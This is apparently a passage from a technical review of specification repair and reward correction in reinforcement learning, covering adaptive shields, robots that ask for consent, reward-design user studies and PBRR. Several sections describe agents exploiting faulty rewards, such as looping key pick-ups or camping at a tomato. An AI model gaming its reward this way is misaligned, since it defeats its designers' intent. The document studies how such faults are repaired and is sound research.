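- Guarantee 2: G(methane → X ¬pump). When there is methane, the pump is off at the next step.
- Assumption 1: two consecutive steps of pumping bring the water down.
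- Assumption 2: G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane). High water and methane never occur together.

If they do occur together, the guarantees contradict each other. A violated assumption triggers the repair:

1. A monitoring program detects the violation and pauses the agent.
2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they allow the observed trace. In the mine, it can simply drop assumption 2.
3. A synthesis tool checks whether the guarantees are still realizable. If they are, it builds a new shield.
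4. If they aren't, the tool returns a counterstrategy, and the learning program weakens the guarantees so that this counterstrategy no longer defeats them. This step may take several rounds.

In the mine, guarantee 1 becomes G(highwater ∧ ¬methane → X pump), so the pump stays off when both dangers are present. Georgescu and colleagues tested this with agents that had trained for 200,000 steps in a mine where the assumption held. The agents also earned rewards for keeping pumping costs down and the water low. These are the results in a mine where the assumption fails:

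| Controller | Success | Reward (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules from the original specification | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed rules from the repaired specification | 100% | −1,018 |
| Learning agent without a shield | 0% | −672 |
| Learning agent, shield with both original guarantees | 0% | −747 |
| Learning agent, adaptive shield | 100% | −765 |

The adaptive shield complies with the repaired rules while keeping most of the learning agent's reward. "Success" here means satisfying the repaired guarantees. No controller could satisfy the original ones once methane and high water had occurred together.

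The choice to change guarantee 1 also depends on a judgement about danger. The program could instead have changed guarantee 2 to G(methane ∧ ¬highwater → X ¬pump), which runs the pump when both dangers are present. That edit also adds one literal, and the resulting guarantees accept the same number of traces of any given length, so neither measure of size distinguishes a repair that risks a flood from one that risks an explosion. Georgescu and colleagues chose between them by assuming that pumping near methane is more dangerous than leaving the pump off when the water is high.

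The second example is the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers at various depths and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The specification has a recurring rescue goal for each of four depths and assumes that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step. In the test, that rate doubles once the tank falls to 48 of its 64 units. According to the repair log, the program removed the assumption that ruled out this change, found the remaining specification unrealizable, and then removed the rescue goals for the two greatest depths.

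With the repaired shield, the submarine never ran out of oxygen, and the agent scored 59 points on average. With a shield for the original specification it scored 0. Two standard methods of safe reinforcement learning also kept the submarine supplied with oxygen, but scored only about 20. Success counted only the oxygen rule, so an agent that never rescued anybody could have scored 100%. (The agent may still rescue deep divers for the points, but the shield no longer keeps that possible.)

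Giving up the third depth may not have been necessary. The submarine moves 4 units of depth per step, so a round trip to the third depth, at 68, takes 34 steps. A full tank lasts only 32 steps at the doubled rate. But if the normal rate returns after each refill and lasts until the tank is down to 48, a tank lasts 16 + 24 = 40 steps, which is enough. Somebody who knew the game could have checked this if the repair had required a person's approval. It did not, although the log is short and readable enough to show to a person.

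### Robots that ask first

Boteanu, Arkin and colleagues (2017), in *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction*, built a robot that asks the user to approve repairs to its specification. When the user tells it to pick up the blue cube, the robot translates the instruction into a GR(1) specification. If the specification is unrealizable, the robot first adds what its sensors detect about the table. If that isn't enough, it uses the counterstrategy, in which the cube may never be in view, to derive the assumption GF observed_cube_blue, which would rule this out. It then asks, "Will the blue block remain within reach?" If the user says yes, the robot adds the assumption and tries synthesis again. It keeps asking questions until synthesis succeeds or the user has rejected every suggestion.

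This is a sensible question to ask a person because it concerns the table rather than the formula, but its wording is too strong. The formula only requires the robot to see the cube again and again, while "remain" suggests that nobody will ever take it away. A user who plans to borrow the cube for a minute would answer "no" and reject an assumption that is true. A second template asks whether the red cube will remain within reach *and* whether the user will remove the block on top of it, but allows only one answer for both.

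Boteanu and colleagues demonstrated the dialogue on a Baxter robot and collected instructions from online workers, but they didn't measure how people answer the robot's questions. Those questions can be based on a wrong formula, since the translation model translated only 42 of 60 instructions correctly, even though it had trained on all 60. If the robot has misunderstood the task, the user may approve an assumption that is reasonable for a task they never asked for.

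A repair can also change the robot's skills and leave the task as it is. Pacheck and Kress-Gazit (2022), in *Physically-Feasible Repair of Reactive, Linear Temporal Logic-based, High-Level Tasks*, give the example of a table-setting robot that must not move drinks over electronics. Its skill for moving a drink starts and ends in permitted places but may pass over a laptop. Their algorithm describes the intermediate states of each skill, suggests a modified skill, and tries to produce a movement that fits. If the movement is physically impossible, it adds this as a constraint and looks for another modification.

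In earlier versions of this method, the user chose which suggestions to try and had to implement them. The 2022 version does both automatically, and the user can instead restrict in advance what may change. This avoids the weakening objection for everything the task mentions, but if no proposition mentions the vase, the new movement may pass through it.

### Which changes need consent

A repair is least likely to distort what the specification's author intended if it leaves the specification unchanged. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, use "repair" to mean changing the policy while the set of safe states stays fixed. Their counterexamples are starting states from which the policy reaches an unsafe state. The algorithm finds some, adjusts the policy to make them safe, and searches again. Simulating every adjustment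 would be slow, so a second network, the safety critic, predicts how safe a run will be. When the critic misses a counterexample, the algorithm corrects the critic too. The method suits a badly trained agent but can't help if the specification is wrong. Boetius and Leue haven't yet tested it in experiments.

The other repairs differ in what the person stands to lose:

| What changes | What the person may lose | Whom to ask |
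|---|---|---|
| The policy | Nothing that the specification mentions | Nobody |
| The specification becomes stricter | Other ways of doing the task | Usually nobody |
| The robot's skills | Anything that no proposition mentions | Somebody who can watch the new movement |
| An added assumption | The guarantees, whenever the assumption fails | Somebody who knows the environment |
| A weaker guarantee | Part of the task, or a safety rule | The person who set the task |

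A program can do some of this sorting by testing whether the repaired specification implies the original. AutoSpec's refinements pass this test. The mine repair also passes, which is surprising because it weakens a guarantee. The original specification applies only when its assumptions hold, so it requires nothing when methane and high water occur together. The repaired one requires the pump to stay off in that case and otherwise has the same requirements as the original. The Seaquest repair fails because the original requires rescues at all four depths when the oxygen behaves normally and the repaired version doesn't.

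A repair that passes the test still needs a person's approval wherever it specifies behavior that the original left open. Whoever wrote assumption 2 was stating a belief about the mine, and probably wasn't allowing the pump to do anything at all if that belief turned out to be false. The rival repair, which pumps near methane, passes the same test.

Little is known about whether people can give that consent competently. The reading experiments suggest that showing them the repaired formula would work badly, and that single traces are easier to judge. The mine's operator could compare the run {highwater, methane}, {} with the run {highwater, methane}, {pump} and say which is acceptable. Showing both runs matters because an operator who sees only the proposed repair may not realize that another was possible.

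Traces work less well for the lost rescues. Any finite run without a rescue at the greatest depth could still continue with one, so no finite trace can distinguish a specification that includes GF rescues4 from one that omits it. The program would have to show a loop that never includes that rescue, or ask in words whether the submarine may leave the deepest divers behind permanently.

There may also be no time to ask the operator. Georgescu and colleagues' program pauses the agent during a repair, but the water in the mine keeps rising. The operator could approve an order of priorities beforehand, using values like those of Kim and Fainekos, and review the repair afterwards. They would need to see what the values lead to in a few example emergencies, because with the same values the program can save either the dry floor or the two rooms, depending on whether it adds the values up or takes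 the largest.

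## Symbolic correction compared with changing reward code

A direct test of symbolic correction would give two groups the same faulty objective, one as a reward machine or formula and the other as reward code, and measure how quickly and how well each group fixed it. The user studies discussed so far cover only formulas and automata, and the two below cover only people choosing and tuning reward functions, so a comparison has to allow for different tasks, participants and measures of success.

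### Choosing between two reward functions

Practitioners usually correct reward code by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, change the code and train again. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, point out that this takes a lot of computation and that the code can overfit to one learning algorithm or one version of the environment. They cite a 2023 study by Booth and co-workers, in which practitioners struggled to design rewards for Hungry-Thirsty, a grid world of only 16 cells where the agent must keep itself fed but can't eat while thirsty.

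Muslimani and her co-workers propose a score that tests a reward function without training an agent. A person ranks some recorded runs, and software works out the total discounted reward of each run. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient then compares the two orderings, pair by pair:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order, and Q is the number that they put in opposite orders. X₀ counts the pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y₀ those that only the person ties. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

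Take three runs in the room with the locked door. The author likes the first run best and is indifferent between the other two. These are the total rewards before discounting:

| Run | Code that pays 0.1 for every pick-up | Code that pays the bonus once |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches the box directly | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Picks up and drops the key for 100 steps | 5 | 0.1 |
| Picks up the key once and waits | 0.1 | 0.1 |

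The faulty code orders one pair correctly, reverses another and breaks the tie in the last, so the coefficient is 0. The corrected code scores 1. If nobody had recorded the run with the repeated pick-ups, both versions would score 1. The coefficient depends on a good collection of failures, as regression tests for a formula do. It would work equally well for a reward machine because it is calculated only from total rewards.

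In the user study, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two ready-written reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty. They had watched clips of 12 ranked runs, and they tried to pick the function that matched the ranking. Everyone worked under all three conditions:

| Information shown | Better function chosen | Workload (1 to 7) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two reward functions | 65% | 3.19 | 661 s |
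| Also the coefficient of each | 93% | 1.96 | 334 s |
| Also the coefficients and a chart of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 | 393 s |

The improvements in accuracy and workload were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not. Three participants made no mistakes even without the coefficient, while six took longer without it and still made worse choices.

The 65% is the most useful figure for comparing reward code with formulas. It equals the accuracy with which people judged STL specifications as valid or invalid in the 2024 experiment, where guessing would also have scored 50%, but the tasks are too different for the match to mean much. Still, reward code doesn't seem easy to read either, since even reinforcement learning researchers could tell little from a short reward function about what an agent would do with it.

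The improvement to 93% is less impressive than it looks. A program had ranked the 12 runs by how long the agent avoided hunger, as a stand-in for an expert's preferences. The researchers used the same measure to decide which reward function was better, so participants could almost read the answer from the coefficient. The recorded times also exclude the time a real expert would spend ranking the runs. Participants only chose between reward functions and did not edit any.

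### Tuning the weights of a lander's reward

A later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), asked people to edit the reward themselves. It used Lunar Lander, a simulation in which the agent has to land a spacecraft between two flags. The reward is a weighted sum of eight features, and 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, chose the weights.

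One of the researchers acted as the domain expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips. Participants watched 15 of these pairs to learn what the expert wanted. Every time they changed a weight, they saw each clip's new total reward and could check whether the expert's preferred clip now scored higher. Six participants also saw the coefficient. Once participants were satisfied with their weights, the researchers trained agents on them.

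| | Without the coefficient | With the coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5 | 6 |
| Mean number of adjustments | 50 | 44 |
| Mean success rate of the trained agents | 20% | 63% |
| Standard error | 20 points | 18 points |

The group with the coefficient also reported a workload about 30% lower on a standard questionnaire.

In the group without the coefficient, the mean success rate was 20%, with a standard error of 20 points. With five participants and rates between 0% and 100%, that is possible only if one person's weights worked almost perfectly and the other four people's almost never got the lander onto the pad. Those four were trained practitioners who had made dozens of adjustments. The default reward function for this environment succeeds every time.

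This is fairly strong evidence that tuning weights is hard, but the evidence that the coefficient helps is weaker. The reported p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. If one more participant in the smaller group had found good weights, that group's mean would have doubled.

Muslimani and colleagues also let a program choose the weights. Their method, Soft-TAC, replaces the count of correctly ordered pairs with a smooth function of the difference in total reward, which gradient descent can maximize. The weights it learned from the expert's 148 comparisons led to successful landings 70% of the time. This was about as good as the results from participants who had the coefficient, and significantly better than the results from those who didn't. A standard loss function for learning from preferences reached 50%, but the difference from Soft-TAC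 wasn't significant in this experiment.

Finding eight weights from scratch is harder than most corrections, which start from a reward function that mostly works. The task was easier in another way because the researchers assumed that the eight features were sufficient, so participants didn't have to notice that a term was missing or that the reward needed to remember an earlier event. Participants couldn't watch an agent trained on their weights before choosing the next change, because training would have taken too long for an interactive study.

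### Adding a learned correction to the reward

An algorithm can also leave the faulty code as it is and learn what to add to it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call this Preference-Based Reward Repair, or PBRR. The new reward is the original one plus a correction g(s, a, s′), which a neural network computes. PBRR also needs a reference policy to compare the agent with, for example one that imitates a few human demonstrations. Each round has four steps:

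1. Train a policy on the current reward, including the correction.
2. Record k runs of this policy and k runs of the reference policy.
3. Get a preference for each of the k² pairs that contain one run of each policy.
4. Retrain the correction on all the preferences collected so far.

The network minimizes a loss with three terms. The first makes the new rewards fit the preferences, assuming that people prefer a run with total reward R₁ to one with total reward R₂ with probability 1/(1 + e^(R₂ − R₁)). The second discourages corrections to pairs that the original reward already ranked correctly. The third discourages corrections to the better run in pairs that the original reward ranked wrongly, so the network mostly lowers the reward of the worse run. Without the last two terms, the network tends to raise the reward for whatever the reference policy did, and the agent learns to copy that mediocre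 policy.

With the faulty code for the key, the formula above predicts that people will prefer fetching the box only 2% of the time when the alternative is 100 steps of picking up and dropping the key. A correction of −0.1 for each drop brings the total reward for the repeated pick-ups down to 0 and raises the prediction to 75%. If someone made the same repair by hand on a reward machine, it would be a visible number on an arrow, but PBRR's correction is spread over the weights of a network with several hidden layers. PBRR's correction also depends only on the current step, so it can't supply the memory that a reward machine has.

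Hatgis-Kessell and her co-workers... tested PBRR on four tasks with known faults:

| Task | Fault in the original reward | Preferences per round |
|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | Standing at a sprinkler also earns reward, though it waters nothing | 361 |
| Merging into motorway traffic | High average speed counts, so cars block the slip road | 361 |
| Giving insulin to a simulated patient | Low treatment costs count more than health | 1,521 |
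| Setting pandemic restrictions | The political cost of lockdowns is missing | 6,241 |

After two rounds, PBRR produced better policies than every rival method on three of the tasks and matched the best rival on the traffic task. With more preferences, it matched or beat all of them on every task. The results are averages over only three training runs. On the insulin task, policies trained for much longer on the repaired reward eventually got worse, so the repair didn't remove every loophole.

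One of the rival methods learned the tomato reward from scratch. After 1,800 preferences, it rewarded the agent for entering any square with a tomato, and the agent stayed at a single tomato to collect this reward repeatedly. The intended reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. This is the same mistake as rewarding every pick-up of the key, but here the mistake came from a learning algorithm rather than a programmer.

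In these experiments, a program, not people, generated the preferences from the true reward function, with some random noise. At ten seconds per comparison, one round would take a person about an hour on the tomato or traffic task and more than 17 hours on the pandemic task. Ranking the runs instead of comparing every pair would save a lot of this time, but the runs are long. Each insulin run has up to 5,760 steps, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues split into three segments for comparison.

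### CEDAR against agents that write code

CEDAR provides the closest thing to a contest between automata and code. Chen and colleagues compared it with Voyager and CodeAct, two agents in which a language model writes programs to carry out a task. The instruction was to craft a diamond pickaxe and keep collecting diamonds, but to sleep at night. Some versions of the code agents also had an assertion, a check that makes the agent sleep if it is night. Each version had five trials:

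| Agent | Found a diamond | Obeyed the constraint | Did both | Mean final health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Voyager with assertions | 4 | 2 | 0 | 8.4 |
| CodeAct | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4.8 |
| CodeAct with assertions | 0 | 3 | 0 | 12.0 |
| CEDAR | 5 | 5 | 5 | 18.4 |

CEDAR's five successes against none for each other agent are unlikely to be luck, even with so few trials (an exact test gives p ≈ 0.008 for each comparison). But the size of the difference is very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 48% to 100% for CEDAR and 0% to 52% for each of the others.

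The assertions failed because they ran only when a program returned control, so a long mining program that started in the afternoon could continue into the night. CEDAR tracks the state of the constraint throughout the run. A programmer who saw one of these failures could put the check inside the mining loop, but the experiment didn't let anyone do this. The result is evidence about how the agents enforce a rule, but it doesn't show how easily a person could correct either of them.

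Chen and colleagues state that they used no human counterexamples in the comparisons with code, but this is hard to reconcile with some of their other figures. The "sleep at night" automaton that one of the researchers corrected with eight counterexamples has nine states, as does the one in the composed controller for collecting diamonds. If these are the same automaton, CEDAR had human help that the code agents lacked; otherwise, the comparison involved no human correction on either side.

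The experiment also tested constraints rather than rewards. CEDAR follows a shortest path through the automaton to an accepting state instead of training a policy on rewards, so it needs no reward values. Its advantage over Voyager was less consistent on crafting tasks without a constraint. When neither agent could reuse stored skills, CEDAR made a diamond pickaxe in 18 of 25 trials and Voyager in 11, but Voyager made a compass in 17 and CEDAR in only 9.

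### What each form makes easier

When a reward is a weighted sum of features, changing one weight changes the total for every run in which that feature appears, and the effect on behaviour can be surprising. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, Muslimani and colleagues' program tried to produce an aggressive driving style by raising the weight on overtaking from 0.5 to 2.7 and reducing the collision penalty to almost nothing. The resulting agents collided and left the track significantly more often than agents with the default weights, but they didn't try to overtake significantly more often.

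An edit to an arrow affects only the traces that pass through it, so it is easier to predict which runs the machine will treat differently. It is still hard to predict what the agent will learn, as with the arrow for dropping the key.

Symbolic specifications have a clearer advantage when somebody adds a rule. Intersecting two automata gives one that accepts exactly the traces that both accept. CEDAR combined a seven-state automaton for collecting diamonds with a nine-state one for sleeping, and only 17 of the 63 possible pairs of states were reachable. Adding two reward functions gives no such guarantee. If the reward is 1 for a diamond and −0.5 for working at night, an agent that can find a diamond in the dark will work at night. A penalty large enough to prevent this may make the agent too cautious to go mining in the evening.

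Part of this advantage disappears when the automaton becomes a reward machine. If breaking the rule ends the episode with no further reward, an agent near the end of an episode has little reward left to lose, so the rule hardly deters it. The designer then has to add a penalty and choose its size, as in reward code.

Symbolic correction also has the advantage that software can compare any two formulas exactly, whereas no program can do this for every pair of reward functions written in a general programming language. Checks on reward code therefore tend to rely on recorded runs, and they can miss important faults. In *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a language model revises reward code, and a program tests each revision before training. A revision passes if successful runs, or enough of them, have a higher average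 reward per step than failed ones.

The test uses average reward per step so that long failed runs don't score well just because they are long. But the agent maximizes total reward, and the faulty code for the key can pass this test. A run that fetches the box in 20 steps earns 1.1, or 0.055 per step, while a hundred steps of picking up and dropping the key earn 5, or 0.05 per step. The successful run has the higher average, but the agent still prefers to keep picking up and dropping the key because the total is higher.

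The exact checks also work on reward code if its author keeps it simple. A function that reads only the propositions and a few Boolean variables has finitely many states, so software can turn it into a reward machine and check the machine. Exact checking depends on limiting what the specification can do, which people can do in either notation.

The limit has drawbacks, however. For the tomato task, the formula that requires the agent to water all nine tomatoes is short, but its automaton needs 512 states to track which ones it has watered. If the labelling function reports each newly watered tomato, a one-state machine can give the reward. But the labelling function then holds all the memory, and checking the machine will not find mistakes there. The sprinkler can also cause false labels if the detector reports tomatoes that only look watered.

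On the insulin task, the fault lies in the balance between cost and health and has little to do with the order of events. A reward machine for this task could have a single state with a numerical reward function attached, which is effectively reward code. STL could set limits on glucose levels, but someone would have to choose the limits. Even in tasks with clear stages, the numbers may be all that needs correcting, as when a person rescaled the MetaWorld rewards. Roy concludes that reward specification has no universal solution and that the right tools depend on the application.

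Symbolic correction therefore looks most promising for faults involving order, memory or forbidden events, provided the labels are reliable. It seems unlikely to help with faults in the relative size of rewards.

### An experiment that could decide it

The experiment would randomly assign programmers to correct either reward machines or reward code. The room with the key would be a good task because it is small enough for participants to retrain the agent quickly during a session. Both groups would use the same propositions from the same labelling function, and the code could store variables between steps. Otherwise the code group would face a disadvantage that real programmers don't have.

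Each fault would need an equivalent version in both forms:

| Planted error | In the reward machine | In the reward code |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated bonus | The arrow for dropping the key pays 0 | A drop resets the variable that records the bonus |
| Missing rule | No arrow for breaking the vase | No test for breaking the vase |
| Skipped step | An arrow on *box* leads from *holding key* to success | The final reward doesn't require an opened door |
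| Penalty too small | −0.01 on the arrow for breaking the vase | −0.01 for breaking the vase |
| Faulty detector | None | None |

The last row is there to catch unnecessary edits, since the right response is to leave the specification alone and report the detector. Before the experiment, software should confirm that the two versions give the same rewards. Each step has one of five events or none, so there are 46,656 label sequences of six steps, which a computer can check in moments.

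Every participant would receive the same recording of a failure, its labels and a few acceptable runs. Both groups should also be able to replay saved runs after an edit. Judging examples helped people in the PICK studies, so giving only one group a replay tool could produce a difference unrelated to notation. A larger experiment could give the tool to half of each group and measure its effect separately.

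Training is harder to balance because programmers already know how to read code, while most have never seen a reward machine. The reward-machine group could practise until they pass a short test, but the researchers should report how long that took, because a team adopting reward machines would have to spend that time too.

The main outcomes would be:

- the time from seeing the failure to submitting a correction;
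- the number of times the participant retrained the agent;
- the behaviour of agents trained on the correction, in hidden test situations and with several random seeds;
- the number of traces that the original specification handled correctly and the corrected one doesn't.

A correction would count as successful if the trained agents behave as intended in the hidden tests and the edit introduces no new errors. The comparison of correction times should account for people who give up early or quickly submit a bad correction, so that they don't make their group look fast.

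The experiment would need about 82 people in each group to detect a difference between success rates of 80% and 60%, with 80% power and a two-sided 5% significance level. Detecting a smaller difference, between 70% and 60%, would take about 356 people in each group. These estimates assume one main result per person. If each person corrects several specifications, the analysis has to account for some people being better at all of them.
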